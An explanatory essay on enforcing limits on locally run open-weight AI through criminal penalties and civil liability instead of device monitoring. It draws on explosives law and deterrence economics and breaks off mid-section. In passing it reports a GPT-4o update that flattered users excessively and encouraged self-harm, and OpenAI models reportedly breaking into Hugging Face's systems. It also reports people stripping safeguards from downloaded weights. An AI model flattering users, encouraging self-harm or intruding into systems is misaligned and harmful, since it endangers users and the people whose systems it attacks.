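# Enforcing limits on local AI through penalties and liability instead of monitoring

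## What is the argument for penalties instead of monitoring?

After-the-fact enforcement means investigating, punishing or suing people once they have broken a rule, without watching everyone beforehand. Governments handle most private conduct this way. For example, the police do not inspect homes for homemade bombs, but anyone who builds one at home risks prison.

People disagree about whether to use penalties instead of monitoring for AI because many developers now publish their models for anyone to download. A company can refuse requests or close accounts when a model runs on its own servers, but not when people run copies on their own computers. A legislature that wants to limit what people do with those copies, such as using one to break into a hospital's network, seems to need either monitoring of private computers or another means of enforcement. One argument for penalties is that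 detectives, prosecutors and courts already provide that other means, so nobody has to monitor private computers.

### Open-weight, hosted and local models

The core of a modern AI model is its weights, a file of billions of numbers learned in training. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary by George Balston for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this file as very expensive to produce, trivial to copy and impossible to recall. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the file, so anyone with enough hardware can copy, change and run it. A *hosted model* runs on a company's servers and people use it over a network, so the company can log, refuse or cut off use. *Local AI* is a model running on hardware that the user owns or controls, where no company can see how it is used.

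Many firms run open-weight models on servers and sell access to them. These firms could screen requests, but few seem to insist on it. RUSI reviewed the published documentation of five such firms and found none that documented a compulsory safety filter on every request and answer. Still, these firms have customers and addresses, and a court can send them an order, whereas local AI involves no such firm.

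Publishing a model's weights also ends the developer's power to correct a mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o, a hosted model, excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards. Several parties in different countries often make small changes to an open-weight model, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable for a harm. According to the same paper, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

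The lack of central control is also why people want these models. A hospital or law firm can run one without sending its data to anyone, and a business can build on one without worrying that the supplier will change or retire it. Some kinds of safety research also need direct access to the weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, says this includes some of its own work.

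### How close to the frontier, and at what price

By most measures, local models are only months behind hosted ones, so the question of how to enforce limits on them cannot wait. Epoch AI, a research organisation that scores models on an aggregate index of capability, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

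AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the most detailed figures on hacking skills. AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

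*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested the model. It placed GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from December 2025 overall, a lag of about six months, and with one from February 2026 on cyber, a lag of about four. By contrast, in an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry put GLM-5.2's successor six to seven months behind on cyber, a wider gap than Epoch's overall average. The tests and the models differ, so it is hard to say whether the cyber gap is wider or narrower than the general one. It is also unclear how long the lag will stay this short. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

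These figures describe the best open-weight models, which most people could not run at home. RUSI estimates that the hardware for Kimi K3, a frontier open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, costs roughly £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. That pays for eight top-end graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The venture investor Tom Tunguz gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. At the same compression, such a laptop has room for a model of at most 32 billion parameters, and in practice a smaller one, because other programs need memory too.

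Small models improve as well, though. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a single consumer GPU, the sort in a gaming PC, matched frontier performance within a year. The finding is more than a year old and covers desktop graphics cards, so it is weak evidence about laptops. If the pattern has held, a good home computer in spring 2027 will run something comparable to the best closed models of spring 2026, including Mythos Preview. Whether it has held is very uncertain, for the reason AISI gives.

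The cost figures matter for enforcement because they divide users by the models they can run. A small number of companies, governments and well-funded groups can run a near-frontier model, and they have to buy or rent a conspicuous amount of equipment to do it. Far more people can run a model about a year behind the frontier on equipment they already own. A government that relied on *endpoint monitoring*, meaning software or inspection that reports what people do on their own devices, would have to watch this larger group.

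Most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed, hosted models, as RUSI points out. This is weaker evidence of local AI's safety than it looks, because companies that host models can see misuse and publish reports on it, and nobody can do that for local AI.

### When the law can act

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard account of when a legal system can intervene. His *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) distinguishes three moments: before an act, after the act whether or not it causes harm, and after harm occurs. The table pairs his examples with possible equivalents for local AI.

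| Moment | Example from ordinary law | Possible counterpart for local AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the act | A fence around a reservoir, so that nobody can pollute it | Testing a model before its developer publishes it; software on private machines that blocks a forbidden use |
| After the act | Punishing someone who shoots at another person and misses | A crime of preparing an attack with a model's help |
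| After harm | Damages for an injured person; a heavier sentence for murder than for attempted murder | Prosecuting or suing the person who used a model to do the damage |

After-the-fact enforcement covers the last two rows and has three tools. A *criminal penalty* is a fine or prison term imposed by the state. *Civil liability* is a duty to pay the people one has injured, who must usually bring the case themselves. *Investigation* is finding out what happened and who did it. The other two tools depend on it, since a court can't sentence an unknown person or order them to pay. Investigators may search a private computer, usually under a warrant, but they do so because they suspect a particular person, whereas monitoring covers people nobody suspects.

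Shavell gives two reasons to punish dangerous conduct after it happens instead of trying to prevent it. First, prevention can be too expensive. Society could prevent bad driving by putting a police officer beside every driver, but this would be absurdly expensive, so it punishes bad drivers instead. Endpoint monitoring of every capable computer looks similarly expensive. Second, when the state cannot tell in advance who will do something dangerous, it does better to punish those who do than to forbid a whole class of conduct. Shavell's example is punishing people who brandish guns instead of banning everyone from carrying them. This reasoning fits general-purpose models well, since almost everyone who downloads one will use it for something harmless.

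His theory also covers cases where this reasoning fails. Sanctions deter less when offenders are hard to identify or have too little money to pay a fine or damages, which makes prevention more attractive. Stepping in early also makes more sense when the state knows more about a danger than the person creating it. His example is an insecticide that the state knows causes cancer and the user does not. Whoever tests a model for dangerous abilities before release may similarly know more about its dangers than the people who use it.

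### The argument step by step

People usually make the case for penalties by way of an example, and the steps between the example and the conclusion tend to go missing. Written out, they are:

1. Governments enforce most bans on private conduct, the ban on home-built explosives among them, without watching people's homes.
2. Those bans work tolerably well.
3. Limits on what people do with local AI resemble those bans in the respects that matter.
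4. Therefore governments can enforce limits on local AI tolerably well without monitoring private machines.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, though a state that doesn't monitor homes may still closely monitor the shops that supply them. The second premise depends on what "tolerably" means. A law against burglary can work tolerably well even if burglaries happen every night, because the city can absorb each loss. The standard would be stricter for a crime that could kill thousands of people at once.

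Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. People can use both explosives and local AI at home, unseen, and most people don't want to hurt anyone with either. But the argument also requires local AI to resemble explosives in the conditions that make punishment effective. Somebody has to notice the harm, investigators have to be able to connect it to a person, and that person has to have something to lose and have thought about losing it. Whether local AI meets these conditions probably varies a good deal from one misuse to the next.

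Premise 3 is also much more plausible for some bans than for others, such as a ban on breaking into computers with a model's help compared with a ban on keeping a copy of certain weights or removing a model's safeguards. A break-in has a victim with every reason to complain, which gives the police somewhere to start. Keeping the weights or removing the safeguards leaves no victim and may change nothing outside the machine, so the police would depend on tip-offs, or on finding the copy while looking for something else.

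The conclusion is only that monitoring is unnecessary. Someone who accepts it could still want other controls, such as rules for developers or for the companies that sell computing power. Someone could also reject premise 3 and still be horrified by endpoint monitoring.

### Who holds it and who doubts it

The view is most often stated as a slogan, that governments should regulate the use of AI and leave the models alone. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a British minister's version. An MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI judged likely to help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On 14 January 2026 the minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government believes in regulating AI "at the point of use" and relies on the laws of each sector. He cited the Procurement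 Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and existing legislation on chemical and biological incidents. Neither gives the government the power to stop a model's release.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, gave the fullest technical defence of this view in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), which he wrote against SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of large models. He separates *release*, which is making weights and code available, from *deployment*, which is running a system that uses them. He argues that weights are lists of numbers that do nothing on their own, so harm can occur only at deployment, and legislators should write their rules for that stage. Much of the law already exists, since using a model to steal or to help make illicit drugs is a crime. On his definitions, a person who builds a downloaded model into a program at home is deploying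 it, so the rules he wants would apply in private homes. He concedes that another developer could always strip the safeguards out of an open-source system, and that regulation of this kind "can only define legal and illegal behaviors". Such rules would therefore depend on enforcement after the fact.

John deVadoss made a similar case in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum for regulating how AI is used rather than the models themselves. So has the venture-capital firm a16z, which has an interest in the outcome because it invests in AI companies. It compares AI to computers, since no single law governs how companies build them, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable for it. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, published on Truth on the Market, also argues for focusing on misuse, and holds that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop it. That is persuasive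 for hosted models but not much help with local ones, where no firm provides access.

The doubters hold a range of views. Writers for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, argue that rules aimed at models and rules aimed at uses may both miss the most distinctive risks of frontier AI, and that a statute should bind large developers as companies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but thinks the law can still work at the right chokepoints, meaning the sellers, hosts and suppliers that an activity has to pass through. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI says that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities at all, because a ransomware gang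 can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, draws the opposite lesson from July 2026, when his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself after OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

Balston fits this argument less neatly. At RUSI, he has proposed that Britain clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminal use becomes routine. In effect, he is asking the state to prepare for after-the-fact enforcement because he thinks it isn't ready yet.

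### The letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

The argument became a public dispute in the summer of 2026. On 16 July Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3. Six days later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built it by *distillation*, training it on the outputs of a model from the American developer Anthropic, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Some officials reportedly wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

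On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at launch, including Nvidia and Palantir (Fortune, 2026), and 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers cannot control them after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose prohibition. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers have, and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that they would never see in a closed one. They ask the government for more computing power for startups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. On safeguards, they favour protections tied to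 demonstrated harms, which is close to acting after the fact. They propose no penalties for people who misuse a model, and they do not say how anyone would find the person behind a modified copy.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days after it came out, the company published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open weights. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks. He asked instead for stricter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He admitted that the testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.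 He also disputed the signatories' confidence that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and was most worried about biology.

Both sides oppose a ban, and neither calls for monitoring private computers. They disagree about whether a developer should have to show that a model is safe enough before publishing it. Amodei wants a check at that stage because only a handful of companies would have to comply, so the state would not have to police millions of users. However, a mistake at that stage would be permanent.

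The US government has moved towards testing AI models, but not the ones in dispute. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the administration's new review of frontier models is voluntary and exempts open-weight models made by American companies. Officials have since discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models but have not restricted it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

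The Chinese government has made the firmest proposal to limit publication. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft export rules under which some of the most capable Chinese models would need approval before their technology could leave the country. One criterion is a size of at least two trillion parameters, which K3 exceeds. The rules would not cover access over a network, so they would mainly affect releases that make local use possible. The draft is open for public consultation until 15 November 2026.

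## How are bans on home-built explosives enforced in practice?

The argument for penalties starts from the claims that governments enforce the ban on home-built explosives without watching people's homes, and that the ban works tolerably well. The first claim is true but incomplete. American federal law even lets people make explosives at home for their own use, but the government inspects the businesses that make and sell explosives, and European governments also restrict who can buy the ingredients. The second claim is harder to check because the US government's annual bombing reports don't include arrests.

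### What American law forbids and allows

Two federal statutes do most of the work, and they treat a bomb differently from the explosive inside it.

The National Firearms Act of 1934 covers *destructive devices*, which under the U.S. Code include bombs, grenades, mines and similar weapons, as well as any set of parts from which someone could readily assemble one. Devices neither designed nor adapted as weapons do not count. Anyone who wants to make a destructive device must apply to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the Act, and get approval before starting. The maker must also pay a $200 tax, as ATF explains in the Federal Register (2026), and register the device in a central federal registry. Congress cut the tax to zero for silencers and short-barrelled guns from January 2026 but kept it for machine guns and destructive devices.

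The U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* makes it a crime to make or possess an unregistered explosive device. This is an *act-based offence*, meaning that the act itself is the crime, even if no one gets hurt. Prosecutors must prove more when the device is unassembled. *Firearms—Destructive Devices—Component Parts*, a Ninth Circuit model jury instruction, requires proof that the defendant knowingly had components that could readily become a bomb, intended to use them as a weapon, and had not registered them. The intent requirement protects people who own such components for ordinary reasons.

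Chapter 40 of title 18, which Congress passed in 1970, covers explosives themselves. It requires a licence for anyone in the business of making, importing or selling them. ATF says people who make explosives for personal, non-business use do not need a manufacturer's licence, so making explosives at home is not in itself a federal crime. This was roughly what Congress intended. The U.S. Code's *Importation, Manufacture, Distribution and Storage of Explosive Materials* (2017) reproduces a declaration in which Congress said it did not want to put "undue or unnecessary" burdens on law-abiding people who use explosives for lawful purposes.

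The freedom to make explosives at home has legal limits. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful acts*, people without a licence or permit may not transport explosives or receive them from anyone else, so a home maker cannot legally drive the product to a friend's farm. Federal storage rules apply to everyone who stores explosives, including people who made their own. Older ATF guidance for hobbyists, *Questions and Answers Hobby Rocket Motors*, told them to use an approved magazine (a secure store for explosives). People with felony convictions, fugitives, unlawful drug users and several other groups may not possess explosives that have crossed state lines. Anyone who turns a home-made explosive into a weapon needs approval under the National Firearms Act.

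States can be stricter. California requires a permit to make, possess or use explosives, according to FindLaw's copy of the state code. Possessing any material with the intent to make an explosive without a permit is a separate felony, even if the person has not made anything yet, and carries two, three or four years in prison (FindLaw, *California Code, Penal Code*).

Federal law also restricts bomb-making instructions, but only in two situations. Section 842(p) of title 18 makes it a crime to teach bomb-making, or to distribute information about it, with the intent that someone use it in a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give the information to a particular person while knowing that this person intends to use it that way. Someone who publishes instructions to the general public without that intent or knowledge does not commit this offence. The same is presumably true of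 a developer who publishes a general-purpose AI model that can answer questions about explosives.

### How cases come to light

When someone quietly makes a bomb at home, there is no victim yet to report it. Investigators depend on signs that other people notice, such as a noise, an injury, an order for materials or a remark to a relative.

Noise can expose people who make explosives, since many of them also test them. CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security, describes recent cases in its information service for bomb squads. On 17 November 2025, police in Princeton, Massachusetts, responded to a report of explosions. They identified a suspect, stopped him three days later and found nine improvised explosive devices in his vehicle. In Lake St. Louis, Missouri, home security cameras recorded an explosion and police arrested two juveniles. Accidents can also expose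 makers. According to ATF's *Questions and Answers*, the agency may inspect the site of any accident or fire where it has reason to believe explosives were involved.

Sellers detect some cases before an explosion. In February 2011 a chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas, and a freight company separately alerted the local police. Investigators put him under surveillance and searched his flat. A jury convicted him in 2012 of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison.

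Undercover work catches people who look for help. In 2010 Mohamed Osman Mohamud tried to set off what he thought was a car bomb at a Christmas tree-lighting ceremony in Portland, Oregon. FBI agents posing as accomplices had supplied the fake. His lawyers argued that the FBI had entrapped him, but the jury disagreed. This method doesn't work against someone who works alone and tells nobody.

Investigators need evidence to get a warrant to search a suspect's home, so searches come late in a case, after a tip or a noise has started it. A search often produces enough evidence for a conviction even if the suspect never hurt anyone, because possession is a crime. Prosecutors can also combine charges. According to *Other Statutes Affected*, an archived Department of Justice manual, people outside the licensing system who break the explosives law will often have broken the National Firearms Act as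 well.

If a bomb does go off, investigators try to trace the bomber from the debris. The best-known example is the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, which killed 168 people. Investigators found an identification number on an axle of the destroyed truck and traced it to a rental shop in Kansas, where staff helped an artist draw the customer. A local hotel manager then identified him as Timothy McVeigh. He was already in jail, because a state trooper had stopped him for driving without a licence plate and arrested him for carrying a gun.

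ATF has a unit that traces commercial explosives to their manufacturer. It also runs a shared database of arson and explosives incidents so that police in one state can look for links to cases in another. The database grew out of a 1996 act of Congress and now holds more than 830,000 incidents.

Tracing often fails, though. ATF's *2025 Explosives Incident Report (EIR)* lists 221 of that year's 702 explosions, nearly a third, as "undetermined." This means investigators finished their work without establishing the cause, and so could not tell whether there had been a crime.

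### How many bombings there are, and how many police solve

ATF's Bomb Data Center publishes the official counts. The table compares the 2025 report with ATF's *2024 Explosives Incident Report (EIR)*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions of all kinds, including accidents | 827 | 702 |
| Bombings | 353 | 254 |
| People killed in all explosions | 35 | 38 |
| People injured in all explosions | 159 | 117 |
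| Recoveries of explosives, devices, ammunition and related items | 7,802 | 8,523 |

ATF's 2025 report gives the fall in bombings as 15 percent, but a fall from 353 to 254 is 28 percent. ATF may have revised the 2024 count since publishing it, as it warns that it sometimes does, or it may have mistakenly repeated the 15 percent figure for all explosions. Federal agencies must report incidents to ATF, but state and local agencies do so voluntarily, so the true totals are probably higher. ATF suggests that changes in reporting may explain part of the overall fall in incidents.

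Few of these cases involve the home chemist that the analogy suggests. ATF's database lists 1,076 main charges (the material that exploded) for incidents from 2021 to 2025. Investigators identified the material in 661 of them, of which 362 were fireworks and similar products and only 86 were home-made explosives. Most of the identified cases therefore involve people who misused, or had an accident with, something they could buy.

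Police also find many more improvised explosive devices than are used in bombings. In 2025 ATF counted 690 recoveries of these devices and 92 bombings that used one. This suggests that after-the-fact enforcement regularly reaches people before they do harm. The recoveries don't amount to hundreds of prevented attacks, though, since some devices may have failed, and their makers may have abandoned others or never meant to hurt anyone.

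Penalties deter few people if nobody expects to face them, so the share of bombings that police solve matters. The annual reports have chapters on explosions, recoveries, suspicious packages, threats, hoaxes and thefts, but none on arrests or convictions. Slate (2013) reported in the week of the Boston Marathon bombing that investigators had solved most American terrorism cases of the previous few decades. But *Abortion Clinic Violence*, a decades-old page from ATF's website, counted 169 arsons and bombings of abortion clinics since 1982 and said that ATF and its partners had solved 77 of them, or 46 percent. That figure includes arson as well as bombings. Federal agents took these crimes seriously and more than half were still unsolved, so the solved share could well be lower for small bombings that attract little attention.

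### What governments control before anyone builds a bomb

The enforcement described so far has mostly been police reacting to events, but the 1970 law also tries to prevent misuse by regulating businesses. A licensed seller may supply explosives only to people with a licence or permit, and must record each customer's name, date and place of birth, address, social security or taxpayer number, and intended use. Anyone who discovers that explosives are missing from their stock must report it within 24 hours. ATF officers may enter the premises of most licence and permit holders without a warrant during business hours to check these records.

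This is fairly intrusive monitoring of a small group. According to ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the agency had 857 industry operations investigators, who inspect licensed businesses, and 2,572 special agents, who investigate crimes. Both groups also deal with guns, which take up much of the agency's time.

The American system has a gap in its control of *precursors*, ordinary chemicals with legitimate uses that can also go into a home-made explosive. Federal law does not require a licence to buy most of them. From 2007, CISA's Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme required about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites to protect their stocks from theft and sabotage. CISA inspected the sites and checked the names of people with access against a terrorism watchlist. Congress let the programme's authority expire on 28 July 2023, which ended the compulsory inspections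 and the checks. Even before then, the programme mostly dealt with large stocks and did not cover people who bought small amounts in shops.

The European Union has gone further. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, divides precursors into a restricted group and a wider reportable group. Members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use restricted precursors above set concentrations unless their country offers licences and grants them one. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions in either group to a national contact point within 24 hours. A transaction may be suspicious if, for example, the customer cannot explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity or refuses to show identification. When a business buys a restricted precursor, the seller must check who the customer is and what the purchase is for, and keep the record for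 18 months.

In Great Britain, a member of the public needs a Home Office licence to buy, import, possess or use regulated explosives precursors. Suppliers must check the licence and photo identification, and report suspicious transactions, significant losses and thefts. British law is stricter about home production than American federal law. Under the Explosive Substances Act 1883, making or possessing explosives in suspicious circumstances is a crime unless the person can show a lawful purpose.

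Neither European system uses random home inspections. The ban on possession legally applies inside the home, but officials rely on sellers to refuse the sale or report the buyer. These sellers and suppliers are chokepoints, and whether AI has any equivalent is a separate question.

### Whether precursor controls work

There is little evidence that these controls prevent attacks. The most thorough American study is a 2018 report by a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, requested by the Department of Homeland Security. The committee ranked precursors by the danger they posed, traced them through the supply chain and found that federal oversight was weakest at retail and online sales to the public. It compared possible remedies, including bans on sales to the public, licences and registries of purchases, but lacked the data to fully compare their costs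 and benefits. It recommended that the department analyse any specific proposal more rigorously.

According to the 2019 EU regulation, the 2013 version helped to reduce the threat. But attackers used home-made explosives in Paris in November 2015 and in Brussels in March 2016, more than a year after the 2013 rules took effect. These attacks do not prove that the rules were useless, because national authorities applied them unevenly and nobody can count the people who gave up after a shop refused to serve them. Some attackers probably also switched to ingredients that were easier to get, which reduces the benefit of any single restriction.

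The lapse of the American chemical-facility programme also doesn't show whether it was preventing large attacks. ATF recorded a 10 percent rise in bombings in 2024, the first full year without the programme, and a fall in 2025. Since most identified charges are fireworks, these numbers would probably look much the same either way. Attacks with stolen industrial chemicals are so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence for or against the programme.

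### Two failures

Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, was a former mathematics professor who lived in a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. A federal task force, which grew to more than 150 full-time staff, examined every recovered fragment and studied the victims' lives for connections, but neither approach identified him. He chose targets who did not know him and avoided parts that investigators could trace to a shop.

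Kaczynski's own writing led to his arrest. In September 1995 the *Washington Post* published his 35,000-word essay against industrial society, after he had offered to stop killing if a newspaper printed it. His brother David recognised the ideas and phrasing and went to the FBI. Agents compared the essay with letters and papers his family supplied, obtained a warrant and arrested him in April 1996. In his cabin they found a finished bomb, bomb components and journals describing his crimes.

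Investigators can physically trace a bomb-maker only if he buys things from other people. This one was careful enough to avoid that, and even with more than 150 staff and 17 years of work, investigators needed a tip from his family to catch him. Because they did catch him, the case also gives some support to after-the-fact enforcement. But they had time to wait for him to make a mistake only because each of his bombs could kill just a few people.

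*Oslo.* On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik set off a car bomb outside government offices in Oslo, killing eight people, and then killed 69 more in a shooting on the island of Utøya. Months earlier, Norwegian customs had sent the Police Security Service, the domestic intelligence agency, a list of several dozen people who had bought chemicals from a Polish supplier, and his name was on it. The names came from an international customs operation set up to spot this kind of purchase, but the security service did not follow up on the list before the attack.

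Breivik's order was small and cheap, which helps explain why nobody treated it as urgent. For his larger purchases, he registered a farming business and bought ordinary farm supplies. An independent commission concluded in August 2012 that the security service could have become aware of him before the attack if it had worked better and looked more widely. The commission did not conclude that the service could and should have prevented the attack. It did conclude that the authorities could have prevented the bombing by carrying out security measures they had already adopted, including closing the street outside the offices to traffic.

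A report about a purchase is only useful if someone has the time and legal power to investigate it, and most flagged purchases are innocent. The method can work well when somebody acts on the report, as in the case of Aldawsari, whose supplier reported him in the same year. One difference is that his supplier reported a single worrying order, whereas Breivik's name reached the security service on a list.

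### What the explosives model depends on

Bans on home-built explosives owe much of their success to facts about explosives that have little to do with how severe the penalties are. Five of these facts seem to matter most.

1. **Physical inputs that pass through sellers.** A bomb-maker needs materials, and usually has to buy them from someone who can refuse, keep a record or call the police. Kaczynski largely escaped this condition, and Breivik got round it by posing as a farmer.

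2. **Danger to the maker.** Explosives are dangerous to build and handle. From 2021 to 2025, explosions in the United States killed 13 suspects and injured 59, by ATF's count. This discourages some people and exposes others, since an explosion at home brings the fire service, and then the police, to the door.

3. **Traces left behind.** An explosion is loud, happens in a particular place and leaves debris. Investigators know at once that something has happened, and can often recover parts that lead to a purchase or a person. The large number of undetermined explosions is a reminder that "often" is some way from "always".

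4. **Bounded harm.** The Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Bombing incidents known to police* lists 36,686 actual and attempted bombings in the United States from 1973 to 1995, with 774 deaths. That is an average of 34 deaths a year, and one for every 47 incidents. The worst attack, in Oklahoma City, accounts for more than a fifth of the total. Each death is a serious loss, but a country can absorb attacks on this scale, as it does burglaries, so the ban can fail many times and still be worth having.

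5. **Many chances to learn.** Hundreds of bombings a year give investigators practice and give legislators evidence of what goes wrong. Plastic explosives are a good example. Terrorists used them to destroy two airliners, one in December 1988 and one in September 1989. In March 1991 governments agreed in Montreal that manufacturers should add a chemical marker that detectors can find, and Congress wrote the requirement into American law in 1996. The remedy took more than seven years, and it came only after hundreds of people had died.

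## When does the threat of punishment deter?

Several of the conditions behind the explosives ban, such as sellers' records and traceable debris, matter because they make the police more likely to catch a bomb-maker. Economists and criminologists have long argued about how much the chance of being caught deters people compared with the size of the punishment. The answer matters for local AI because replacing monitoring with penalties depends on harsh punishments deterring people even when they are rare.

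### The expected penalty

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker treated crime as a choice like any other. A person offends if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. On this view, criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not necessarily in their motives.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, reduce this to a comparison of two numbers. Call the offender's gain g, the chance that the state catches and punishes them p, and the size of the punishment s. The person offends if

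g > p × s

The right-hand side is the *expected penalty*. A 1 percent chance of a $10,000 fine is an expected penalty of $100. The rule assumes a *risk-neutral* person, someone who minds that 1 percent chance exactly as much as a certain loss of $100.

The same reasoning gives the fine that makes an offender bear the full harm. If an act does harm h and the chance of being punished is p, the fine should be h/p, because the expected fine is then p × (h/p) = h. Someone who faces this fine will go ahead only if they gain more than their victims lose. That makes sense for a factory deciding whether to pollute, but few people would want to count a hacker's gain from attacking a hospital as a benefit. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) acknowledge this objection in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, and accept that leaving out such gains would tend to justify heavier penalties and more effort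 to catch people.

Suppose someone uses a local model to break into a company's network, gains $10,000 and does $1 million of damage. Suppose also that the police catch one such offender in a hundred. (Nobody knows the real figure, so this one is only illustrative.) For the expected fine to equal the damage, the fine would have to be $1 million divided by 0.01, or $100 million. But if the offender owns only $50,000, a court can't collect more than that, so the expected fine is $500, a twentieth of the gain. To deter this person with fines alone, the police would have to catch about one offender in five.

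If offenders could always pay their fines, the state could deter them with large fines imposed rarely. *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of people who each own $10,000. A 10 percent chance of a $1,000 fine and a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 fine both have an expected value of $100, so they deter a risk-neutral person equally, but the second needs far less policing. This argument is probably the best theoretical support for using penalties in place of monitoring. However, a fine can't exceed what the offender owns, and once it reaches that level, any further fall in the chance of capture reduces deterrence.

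Court errors also weaken the threat. Wrongful acquittals lower the expected penalty for breaking the law, and wrongful convictions give people less reason to obey it, because the state may punish them anyway. In Polinsky and Shavell's model the two error rates add together, so if courts wrongly acquit 20 percent of the guilty people who come before them and wrongly convict 10 percent of the innocent, the threat loses 30 percent of its force. Courts are likely to make more of both errors when a harm is hard to trace to a person.

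### What prison adds

Prison can punish people who have no money, which is a large part of why countries use it for theft and violence. It also stops prisoners from committing most crimes while they are inside. But it is expensive, so economists generally recommend fining offenders first and adding prison only when they can't pay any more.

In the break-in example, the offender gains $10,000 and faces a 1 percent chance of capture. A prison sentence will deter them only if it seems at least as bad as losing $1 million. If they would pay $50,000 to avoid each year in prison, the sentence has to be at least 20 years. If the chance of capture were 0.1 percent, it would have to be at least 200 years, which is longer than anyone can serve.

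This favors long sentences by assuming that the twentieth year weighs as much as the first. Shavell gives reasons to doubt that. Prisoners may get used to prison life, much of the shame comes from having been to prison at all, and people tend to care less about the distant future. If the offender discounts each later year by 10 percent, even an endless sentence would be equivalent to a loss of only about $550,000. At a 1 percent chance of capture, the expected penalty would be $5,500, and they would go ahead. A ten-year sentence with a 3 percent chance of capture would be barely enough to deter them. For people like this, extra years soon add little to the expected penalty, which still rises in proportion to the chance of capture.

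Very long sentences for lesser crimes also leave little room to punish worse ones more severely. Polinsky and Shavell call this the problem of *marginal deterrence*. If kidnapping carries the maximum sentence, a kidnapper has no legal reason to spare the victim. Similarly, if removing a model's safeguards carried the same sentence as using the model to shut down a hospital, someone who had already done the first would not face a longer sentence for doing the second.

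### Acting before harm or after it

If penalties can't be made large enough or likely enough, the state has a reason to intervene earlier. In Shavell's general theory, when the law should intervene depends on four factors.

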